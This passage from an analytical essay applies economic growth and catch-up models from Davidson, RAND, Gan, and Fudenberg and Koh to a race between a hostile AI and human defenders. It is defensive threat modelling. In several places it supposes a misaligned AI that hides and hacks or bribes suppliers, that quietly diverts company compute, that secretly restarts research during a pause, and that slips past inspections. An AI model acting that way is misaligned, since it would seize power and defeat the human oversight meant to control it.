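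The attacker may eventually have little use for public research. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes a scenario in which AI designs differ so much that improvements to one do not work in another. An attacker that had redesigned itself to that extent would have to find nearly all its new ideas alone. That would slow it down at first, but the defender could also no longer benefit much from ideas leaked or stolen from the attacker.

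A defender can use more of the attacker's ideas if their designs are similar, but Bostrom warns that AIs built from the same code might all have the same flaw in how people control them. If that flaw made the attacker hostile, a defender that copies the attacker closely enough to catch up might turn hostile too.

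## Two economic models of a lead that compounds

Kokotajlo's toy model counts ideas, but an AI also needs chips, electricity and factories. Two economic models address whether a lead in AI would let one side get further ahead in all of these at once. Both describe rival countries whose AIs obey them, so some of the models' conclusions change if the leader is a hostile AI.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

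Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. Today this would be very hard, because economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth would get faster as its economy got larger.

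Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output today, Y(t) is its output t years from now, and k sets the overall pace. This is the solution of dY/dt = kY², the growth law with p = 2, now applied to a whole economy instead of software. The percentage growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Rearranging gives

1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt

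which means that 1/Y falls by the same amount every year in every country. It starts lower in the larger economy, so it reaches zero there first, and output becomes infinite at that point.

In the following table, one economy starts 50 percent larger than the other and grows by 3 percent a year at first (k = 0.02).

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
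| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 | 86% |
| 32 | 38 | 2.8 | 14 | 93% |
| 33 | 150 | 2.9 | 51 | 98% |

The smaller economy stays just under 17 years behind. The argument does not require infinite output. In Davidson's own example, a 50 percent lead at today's growth rate of 3 percent puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both economies later speed up until they double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

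Davidson then considers several objections, including that countries trade. The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, they would grow three times as fast as it did. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

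Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce almost three quarters of the total. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half.

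Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and replacing them would mean rediscovering much of what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. But if all output fell by the same factor, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. If output doubled every year, the leader would soon make up the loss.

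The assumption of equal losses is doubtful for a hostile AI. An attacker that controls data centers but no chip factories would lose its supply of new chips as soon as trade stopped, while the defenders would lose only what the attacker had been selling them.

### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson considers diffusion the strongest objection. It helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Blocking diffusion would be hard, because a country that sells robots abroad can't stop buyers from taking them apart to see how they work. Even limited information can help competitors. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a graph of how performance improved with more computing power was enough to make similar systems much easier to build.

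The leader's own companies would also weaken its lead by selling advanced technology abroad. A firm that does this keeps all the profit, but its whole country loses some of its advantage when foreigners learn how the technology works. Davidson therefore thinks the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop such sales. The actors most likely to make that effort are a group that had seized power in a coup and an American-led alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

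Kokotajlo replied that copying, like spying, may not speed up as much as research does. Foreign engineers may still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects leaks to stop once AIs replace human researchers. No person would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a workforce of AIs in a data center, and an AI that was far ahead would be harder to hack.

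Davidson answered that if AI makes inventing 100 times as fast, it should speed up copying just as much, since copying is like inventing with extra clues. He was imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining countries with much weaker AI or none. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could be worth 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He agreed that copying might be too slow in that case. He still expected followers to get a second chance once software stopped improving, if building new factories and robots then took many years. Kokotajlo doubted that the leader would leave the followers alone for that long.

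Diffusion would probably hinder a hostile AI less than it hinders a country. Davidson thinks technology spreads more through sales and publication than through spying and hacking, and an AI in hiding would neither sell nor publish. But if a misaligned AI's developer still sells access to it, customers could learn from its output.

Even technology that spreads may not help a follower quickly. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali, and today it is about 25 times as high, although Mali has long had access to most of the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, points out that new technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the difference in how intensively countries use them has grown. The essay models poor countries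 that automate their economies ten years after rich ones. If growth in the rich countries accelerates to 18 percent a year, income in the poor countries after 25 years is a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

The delay in this model occurs mainly because automation takes expensive machines. A defender could face the same problem if it stole a training method that required more chips than it had.

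The attacker needs other people's resources too. Davidson expects a leading country's AIs to work with foreign factories, workers and raw materials because most of these are abroad, and foreign suppliers could demand a large share of the gains. ASML could refuse a leader's offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader's AI could get around a supplier that refused by hacking it, buying it or bribing its staff. A supplier also has to know its customer is hostile before it can refuse, which is hard if the attacker buys through ordinary companies.

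### Defenders that pool their resources

If trading partners count as one economy, so do defenders that work together. By Davidson's equation, an attacker with 30 percent of output would outgrow any of seven defenders that had 10 percent each. If the seven pooled everything, they would have 70 percent and outgrow the attacker.

The benefit of merging depends on how strongly growth accelerates. Under the general law, dY/dt = kY^p, seven equal defenders that merge into one economy grow 7^(p−1) times as fast as each would alone. They grow seven times as fast if p is 2, but only 21 percent faster if p is 1.1. If p is 1, size makes no difference to the growth rate, and neither side can outgrow the other.

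Davidson's 50 percent condition also assumes that both sides have equally good technology. Companies in a coalition can pool their outputs and their chips, but not their software efficiency, because two companies with the same mediocre AI don't get a better one by working together. By the earlier condition, the coalition closes a software gap if c > g^(1−1/r), where c is the ratio of its computing power for research to the attacker's. Its share of the two sides' total is c/(1 + c), and the next table gives the share above which it gains ground.

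| Attacker's software advantage | r = 1.2 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| 10 times | 59% | 76% | 82% |
| 60 times | 66% | 89% | 94% |

Half the chips are enough for the defenders only when their software is as good as the attacker's. If the attacker's software is ten times better and r = 2, the defenders need more than three quarters of the chips.

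Suppose seven defenders each have a third of the attacker's chips, the attacker's software is four times as good as theirs, and r is 2. Alone, each defender falls further behind. Together they have 2.33 times the attacker's chips, slightly more than the twofold advantage they need to catch up. With the growth rates from the earlier example, in which the attacker's software quality becomes infinite after 12 months, the coalition's software catches up after nine months, but by then the attacker's software is 16 times better than it was at the start. If one member leaves, the coalition has exactly twice the attacker's chips and the attacker's software stays four times as good. If the attacker gets that member's chips, the coalition has only 1.5 times as many chips as the attacker and the software gap grows.

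A coalition this close to the threshold is fragile, and each member has reasons to leave. One member may profit from selling chips to the attacker while harming all the others, just as a firm's sales abroad can harm its country. Davidson also worries that any winning bloc could itself split. Once 51 people out of 100 have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the winners could outgrow the remaining 25, so people who foresee this may refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology or AI-enforced commitments could hold a bloc together. A hostile AI that threatens every member would also give them a strong common interest, provided they agree that it is hostile.

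Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed in 2019 about whether such coalitions would form. Kokotajlo noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could always unite against the most powerful one, yet usually don't. He expected two or three blocs of similar strength. Christiano thought the coalition would simply be the world economy. Companies pay to use one another's private inventions, so a project that refused to sell anything would soon lack the money to keep up. This argument is much weaker for an attacker that steals what it needs or uses a company's budget without its knowledge.

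The 50 percent condition also assumes that everyone gets the new technology at about the same time. A sole owner could start far below half if it grew fast enough before others got the technology. Davidson imagines a company that has the only advanced AI for a while and buys $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's machines could copy themselves and double in number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. Davidson considers this unlikely, and had estimated that such machines would take about a year to double when AI first reached human level. At that pace the same growth would take nine years, giving the world plenty of time to react. He later thought the company's chances were better than this suggests, because by the end of a software intelligence explosion its AI could design much faster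 machines.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to seize something that followers can't copy. Davidson notes that a country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would then catch up. But if the country had already claimed most of the solar system's energy, the others would still be behind even with the same technology. An attacker could similarly take control of most of the world's chips before its software stopped improving.

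### RAND's three gaps

In Davidson's equation, an economy's growth rate depends only on its size. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma, instead tracks three gaps between a leading and a following country, each of which can widen the others. Technology (x) is how good a country's AI is. Deployment (z) is how much work the AI does across the economy. Hardware (h) is the chips, data centers and power available to run it.

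Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A technology gap Δx of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader is twice as good, and 4.6 means it is 100 times as good. With time in years, the equations are

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

RAND's β and λ are unrelated to the β and λ in the law for software research, and its τ is not a time lag.

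| Term | Meaning | Range in RAND's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
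| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative λx means that the technology gap shrinks by itself because knowledge spreads. At −0.14, the logarithm of the ratio halves every five years. A positive λx means that the gap adds to its own growth, as it would if better AI did better AI research. Because of the min in the first line, an AI learns only from work it does, not from deployment that a country wants but lacks the hardware for. Because of the max in the second line, the hardware shortage takes effect only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

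The income gap, Δy, completes the system:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here κ is ordinary capital per person, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which RAND sets at 0.3. If investment adjusts quickly, Δκ and Δy both soon equal Δx + Δz. If it adjusts slowly, income takes longer to reflect the technology gap, but with enough hardware the delay does not change whether the gap grows or shrinks.

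### When the gaps grow

Suppose the head starts are over, so that φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and both countries have enough hardware. The first two equations then no longer depend on the third:

d(Δx)/dt = λx Δx + β Δz

d(Δz)/dt = ρ Δx + λz Δz

To find out whether the gaps grow, one can look for solutions in which both change at the same rate γ (gamma), so that d(Δx)/dt = γΔx and d(Δz)/dt = γΔz. Substituting these and eliminating Δx and Δz gives

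(γ − λx)(γ − λz) = βρ

This is a quadratic equation with two solutions for γ. They add up to λx + λz, and their product is λxλz − βρ. The gaps shrink from every starting point only if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

λx + λz < 0

λxλz > βρ

Self-reinforcing technology (λx above 0) is one way to break these conditions. RAND links this case to the first condition, but a positive λx always breaks the second. Because λz is negative, λxλz is also negative and cannot exceed βρ.

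The other way is a loop between deployment and learning. A better AI gets more work (ρ), and that work produces data that improve it further (β). If βρ is greater than λxλz, the gap grows even though λx is negative and knowledge keeps spreading to the follower. RAND's example sets λx and λz to −0.2 and β and ρ to 0.9. Without the loop, the logarithm of each gap would halve every three and a half years. With it, γ is 0.7 and the logarithm doubles every year, so a twofold lead in both technology and deployment becomes fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three.

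This loop could help the defender, which can openly work for millions of customers in a way that a hostile AI in hiding can't. In RAND's example, the attacker's technology starts out twice as good, but the defender's AI does three times as much work. The defender's technology draws level after about ten months and then pulls ahead. But if the attacker is the most popular commercial AI, the loop helps the attacker. The speed of the loop is a guess, because nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI.

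Hardware shortages change the conditions. A country with too few chips can't deploy its AI as widely as it would like, so Δh takes the place of Δz in the first equation. With fast investment, the same algebra shows that the gap shrinks only if λx + λh + μ is negative and

λx(λh + μ) > βμ

The loop now includes income. A better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which allow more deployment, and the AI learns from being deployed. In the same example, with λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the gap still grows, but its logarithm doubles only every four and a half years. In another of RAND's examples, the gap shrinks because hardware is scarce, but would grow if hardware were plentiful. Limiting everyone's access to chips could therefore help a defender, as long as the attacker can't get around the limit.

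### How large the self-reinforcement could be

RAND had no direct measurement of λx, so it derived an upper bound from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software doubles about every six months. This is a logarithmic growth rate of

ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 per year

RAND assumes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast. The leader would then gain an extra (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 4.2 per year over a follower without automated research. RAND counts only half of this, because software is only part of what makes a country's technology good, and keeps only a quarter of the remainder, because the follower would copy the rest:

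λx ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

RAND rounds this down to 0.5. Both fractions are assumptions and would differ for a hostile AI. If an attacker let nothing leak, the 0.25 would become 1 and the result would be 2.1. If only the quality of the AI software mattered, the other fraction, 0.5, would also become 1 and the result would be 4.2.

RAND also uses the number in a way that doesn't match how it was calculated. The calculation produces a fixed speed, because a leader that improves four times as fast gains the same amount on the logarithmic scale each year, whatever its current lead. But the model multiplies λx by the gap. The two agree only when Δx is 1, a lead of 2.7 times. The model widens larger gaps faster than the calculation supports, and smaller gaps more slowly.

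A better way to get λx is from the law dA/dt = kA^p. If two AIs follow this law and neither copies from the other, a small percentage gap between them grows at a rate of about p − 1 times the current growth rate of software. If software doubles every six months, p = 1.1 gives a λx of 0.14, and a λx of 0.5 requires a p of about 1.36. This λx would rise as software growth sped up, while RAND keeps λx constant throughout its 20-year simulations.

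### RAND's simulations

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges above. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. The next table averages the runs with fast and slow investment.

| Length of head start | Gap shrinks | Gap grows, but income ratio is below 100 after 20 years | Income ratio reaches 100 within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
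| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The gap grows in about 79 percent of all runs. The length of the head start hardly affects this share, because whether the gap grows depends on the feedback between the gaps, not on their size. A longer head start makes a growing gap reach 100 sooner. In the middle group, the gap grows so slowly that the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A defender in that group might not notice it was falling behind, but it would have a lot of time to respond.

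Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Another 80 reached it through the loop between income and hardware, and only two through deployment and learning alone. The loop between deployment and learning rarely dominates for long, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware.

The high share of runaway leads reflects the ranges RAND chose more than what is likely to happen. RAND drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive value. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the runs with a negative λx. Someone who thinks AI research has strongly diminishing returns should therefore expect a far smaller share of runaway leads than the table shows. The simulations are more useful as evidence that the sign of λx matters more than anything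 else in the model.

Runaway leads took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold income gap with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to RAND's summary, although the fastest runs took about three. These times are a poor guide to how long a defender would have, since an attack might succeed long before the attacker's side of the economy was 100 times as large as the defender's.

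### Acting early and acting late

RAND also tested what a follower could do after falling behind. For each run that reached a hundredfold gap, it reran the model from the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, with some parameters changed.

It compared two policies, denial and containment. Denial cuts the leader off from advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its data centers. At medium strength, it reduces β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. Containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength, it reduces ρ by 20 percent and β by 10 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak version of each policy makes these changes half as large, and the strong version makes them 1.5 times as large.

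| Policy, starting at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gap avoided if λx is above 0 | Hundredfold gap avoided if λx is below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Against self-reinforcing technology, even strong denial usually fails, and where it fails it delays the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. A major reason is that strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a leader starting at 0.3 still has 0.24 and keeps pulling away. RAND chose the policy sizes itself, and they are small compared with what a defender might attempt in an emergency. For example, shutting down all the attacker's data centers would stop its research, if the defender could find them.

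RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in about 25 percent of runs if it starts early, more than twice the share if it starts at a fivefold gap. The conclusion has less support when λx is negative. Strong denial then works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and if it starts at a fivefold gap, it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. A defender that has missed the early window in such a case should still act forcefully. However, these results come from only about 80 runs.

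The model also leaves out much of what would decide a conflict with a hostile AI. It measures income, not military power or the ability to break into computers. It has only two sides, so a follower can't find allies. It also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want and that nobody loses control of them. The leader in RAND's model can therefore count on its own country's factories and workers, which a hostile AI would have to deceive, seize or replace. But a hostile AI inside a defender's country could sabotage the policies that RAND tests.

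In RAND's equations, a gap can also grow without limit, partly because the follower's ability to catch up never improves relative to the size of the gap. RAND notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, fewer gaps would run away, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. That would protect a defender only if the gap leveled off below the size an attack requires.

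## Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader

In RAND's model, the leader pulls ahead faster the larger its lead is. In Gan's model, the leader's speed doesn't depend on its lead, and the follower learns more from the leader the further behind it is. The model can be used to calculate how long a follower needs to catch up, and whether it can do so while the leader keeps moving. Gan models two rival countries, which might agree to pause. A hostile AI would not, but the equations also apply to a leader that never stops.

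### The follower's equation

The follower improves through its own research and through copying:

dB/dt = a + δ(F − B)

F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's. The constant a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. This δ is unrelated to the δ in Jones's equation. The gap F − B is a difference in points on Gan's capability index, not a ratio. If δ is 0.1, a follower that is 50 points behind gains 5 points a month from copying, and one that is 10 points behind gains 1. Copying stops if the follower gets ahead. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its chips and AI improve, but treating a as constant makes the equation solvable by hand.

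The copying term has the same form as one in Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They noticed that well-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbor had succeeded with them. In their first model, the technology in use trails the best known technology by a fixed number of years. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt new methods faster when there is more to gain. In their second model, the technology in use improves at a rate proportional to how far it is behind the best known technology, and education determines the proportion.

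If the best technology improves by a fraction g per year and users close a fraction c of the gap per year, the ratio of the best technology to the technology in use settles at 1 + g/c. With g at 5 percent and c at 10 percent, the best technology ends up 1.5 times as good as the technology in use, a lag of 8.1 years. If g rises tenfold and c stays the same, the ratio rises to 6, although the lag falls to 3.6 years. If c also rises tenfold, the ratio stays at 1.5. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether copying will speed up as much as invention, which in this model determines whether the ratio will grow.

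Nelson and Phelps's follower does no research of its own. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) added that research in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* and compared two versions of the copying term. In one, as in Nelson and Phelps's model, copying adds more to the follower's growth rate the further behind it is, without limit. Every follower then ends up growing as fast as the leader. In the other, a distant follower has trouble using the leader's technology, so copying can never add more than a limit, c, to its growth rate. If the leader grows faster than c plus the follower's own rate of innovation, the follower keeps falling further behind.

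The next table shows the difference for a defender whose own research adds 2 percent a month and whose c is 10 percent.

| Attacker's growth per month | Final ratio if copying has no limit | Final ratio if copying adds at most 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 15% | 2.3 | grows forever |

Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit the second version better. Under that version, 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. Countries are a loose analogy for AIs, but the finding is consistent with Bostrom's suspicion that a project with much older technology can't use the latest methods. Gan's equation has no such limit, so it may overstate how well a defender that is already far behind can keep up. If an attacker's growth rate kept rising, it would eventually exceed any fixed limit on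 the rate of copying.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers improve more where they are further behind. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found this pattern across categories of tasks on LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. However, they explain it as developers choosing to invest where they trail, which doesn't require them to copy the leader.

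### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

If the leader halts, F stays fixed and the gap G shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The number u is the follower's speed from copying at the moment of the halt, divided by its speed from its own research.

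Gan compares T* with what he calls the raw lead, the gap divided by the follower's speed at the moment of the halt, or G₀/(a + δG₀). If both sides had been moving at that speed, the raw lead is simply the lag in time. Dividing one by the other gives

T*/raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

This value is 1 when the follower copies nothing, and it rises without limit as the follower relies more on copying. A follower that does no research of its own never fully closes the gap, because each month it closes only a fraction of what remains.

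The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time in Gan's main case come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). That paper puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reason is that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

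For catch-up time to be twice as long as the lead, u must be about 3.9, which means copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. With the table's initial gap of 100 points, δ is 13.3 percent a month and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap in points | Follower's speed in points per month | Share of progress from copying |
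|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

At its original speed, the follower would have caught up after six months, but by then it still has almost a third of the way to go. The last 12 points take as long as the first 41. Someone who watched only the first three months would expect it to catch up much sooner than it does.

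The 80 percent figure depends heavily on the estimated lead. If the catch-up time is kept at twelve months, a four-month lead implies that copying accounts for 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

A defender could reduce its catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2 by doubling either its own research or its rate of copying. It can double its research by using more chips, but its rate of copying also depends on how well the attacker keeps secrets.

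### When the leader keeps moving

If the leader advances at a steady speed ν (nu), the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

A large gap shrinks because the follower copies a lot, and a small gap grows because it copies little. The two effects balance at the resting gap,

G* = (ν − a)/δ

If ν is at least a, the resting gap is zero or positive and the follower never passes the leader. Copying narrows the gap but can't put the follower ahead, because the follower has less to copy as it catches up. If ν is below a, the resting gap is negative and the follower passes the leader through its own research.

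In the example with 100 points, if people slowed the attacker to 2 points a month, below the defender's own 3.4, the defender would pass it after about 18 months. If they slowed it to 5 points a month, the defender would get within 12 points of the attacker and stay there. The next table shows where the gap settles for the same defender.

| Attacker's speed in points per month | Resting gap in points | Lag in months | Catch-up time in months if the attacker then halted |
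|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 16.7 | 100 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 33.3 | 225 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 727 | 7.3 | 25.5 |

The lag at rest is (1 − a/ν)/δ, so it cannot exceed 1/δ, or 7.5 months, however fast the attacker moves, but the gap can grow without limit. If the attacker's speed rises from 16.7 to 100 points a month, the lag grows by just over a month while the gap grows sevenfold.

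The gap also settles slowly, with its distance from the resting gap halving about every five months. If the attacker keeps accelerating, the resting gap grows before the actual gap can reach it. If the attacker's speed doubles every six months and the defender's own research does not speed up, the gap eventually doubles every six months too.

### The calibration and a race at full speed

In Gan's full model, the leader takes 18 months to climb from 0 to 1. The follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by copying, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

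Gan chose both numbers, which nobody has measured, so that the follower starts six months behind, initially moves as fast as the leader did six months earlier, and needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that halts. The lead, the catch-up time and the 18-month climb are judgments from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that chips double every six months, that quadrupling the research chips doubles the speed of research, and that research with the same chips is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0.

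The result for the follower's own research, 13 percent of the leader's pace, looks low. Under these assumptions, the leader could do that much research with 1.7 percent of its chips. A follower that had 10 percent of the leader's chips and used them equally well would run at 32 percent of the leader's pace. It would depend less on copying and would catch up in less than a year if the leader stopped.

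To model a hostile leader that never pauses, one can run Gan's equations with both sides at full speed. The defender starts 0.06 behind the attacker and is 0.10 behind after six months, 0.19 after twelve and about 0.64 after eighteen, when the attacker reaches 1. That final gap is only slightly less than the 0.71 for a follower that repeats the leader's path six months late without copying anything. The gap grows elevenfold even though the lag falls from six months to about five and the catch-up time from twelve months to about ten.

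The equations also show what the defender gains from copying and from chips.

| Defender | Its capability when the attacker reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| Own research at 0.13 of the attacker's pace, no copying | −0.01 |
| Own research at 0.13 of the attacker's pace, with copying | 0.36 |
| Own research at the attacker's pace, no copying | 0.61 |

All three start at −0.06. Without copying, Gan's follower stays close to that value for 18 months. A defender with as many chips as the attacker does much better without copying, because its research speeds up as its AI improves, whereas copying closes only a fixed fraction of the gap.

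If a hostile AI leaks less than a country does, a δ fitted to America and China is too high for that AI. Gan finds that halving δ raises the time needed to catch up with a halted leader from 12 to 14.9 months. With no copying, catching up would take about 20 months.

The attacker may not need many chips to stay ahead of a defender that relies on copying. At full speed, Gan's leader uses half its computing power for capabilities research. It could cut that share to 0.86 percent and still never fall behind, although the follower would come very close. A misaligned AI inside a company could perhaps divert that much computing power without anyone noticing.

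### What a pause does to the catch-up time

Gan mostly studies a pause that both countries observe. Their capabilities stay fixed, but they keep installing chips. If the follower secretly resumes research, it needs less time to catch up to the leader's level the later it starts. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the capability gap is the same in each case.

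The clock runs faster if the follower does more of its own research. Each follower in the next table starts six months behind.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Initial share of progress from copying | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
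| 1.00 (same computing power) | 0% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The follower in the last row needs less time than its six-month lag because it has more chips than the leader had when it covered the same ground. Without copying, Gan's formula for the catch-up time in months is

T = 12 log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−τ/12)) / (κ × 2^(n/12)))

Here τ is the lag in months, n is how many months the pause has lasted, and κ (kappa) is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's. The 12s come from Gan's assumption that research capacity doubles every 12 months.

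A hostile AI would not keep such an agreement, but people might be able to stop its research by force, for instance by cutting it off from its data centers. They would have to keep it stopped for the full catch-up time. In the example with 100 points, a six-month interruption would leave the defender 31 points behind. If the attacker then resumed at its old speed, the gap would grow back toward 100.

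A follower that overtakes the leader may not stay ahead. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and passes the waiting leader. It then has nothing left to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader resumes on schedule and still reaches 1 first, in month 39.6. A defender that took the lead mainly by copying would have to use that lead quickly or find another source of progress.

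A pause could also help an attacker if the hostile AI belongs to one of the countries or companies that agreed to it. Suppose the two sides are equally capable when they pause, and the hostile AI secretly restarts research with one side's chips. It would need 12 months to make a year's worth of full-speed progress if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 7.0 months if it restarted after one year, and 3.9 months if it restarted after two. A pause that also stopped the growth in computing power would prevent this speedup.

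Gan proposes monitoring with enough inspections that neither government expects to gain by cheating. At the start of the pause in his example, this requires only a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret program within twelve months. That might be enough for a government that prefers a mutual pause to a race to comply, but a hostile AI might not want the pause at all, and a secret program started anyway would have a 68 percent chance of going undetected for those twelve months. Raising the chance of detection to 95 percent would take almost eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times what either country would agree to pay for in the example.

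Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough to act on it. If the follower starts cheating one year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who find out after ten months are too late. If it had cheated at the start of the pause, the same delay would have left them two months to respond.

### The cost of reacting late

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms and calculate how large a lead one can build before the other reacts. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. They can agree to advance only as fast as safety research does, at a speed g below 1. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay L, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

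If one firm secretly switches to full speed, it gains 1 − g on the other for every month that the other doesn't notice. When the other firm finds out and also goes to full speed, the first is ahead by

L(1 − g)

With a delay of six months and an agreed speed of half the maximum, the lead is three months' worth of full-speed progress. At a fifth of the maximum, it is 4.8 months' worth. A defender that develops slowly for the sake of safety therefore loses more from each month of delay.

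The lead is permanent in this model because both firms have the same top speed and can't copy each other. If the slower firm could copy at Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month, the lead would halve in six and a half months. With recursive self-improvement and no copying, the lead could grow.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a reason to hold back, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is high enough, they can keep to the agreed slow pace however long the delay is. At intermediate risk, they can do so only if the delay is short, and at low risk they can't do so at all. A hostile AI that wanted to take control would not share their interest in avoiding the disaster, so even a high risk would not hold it back.

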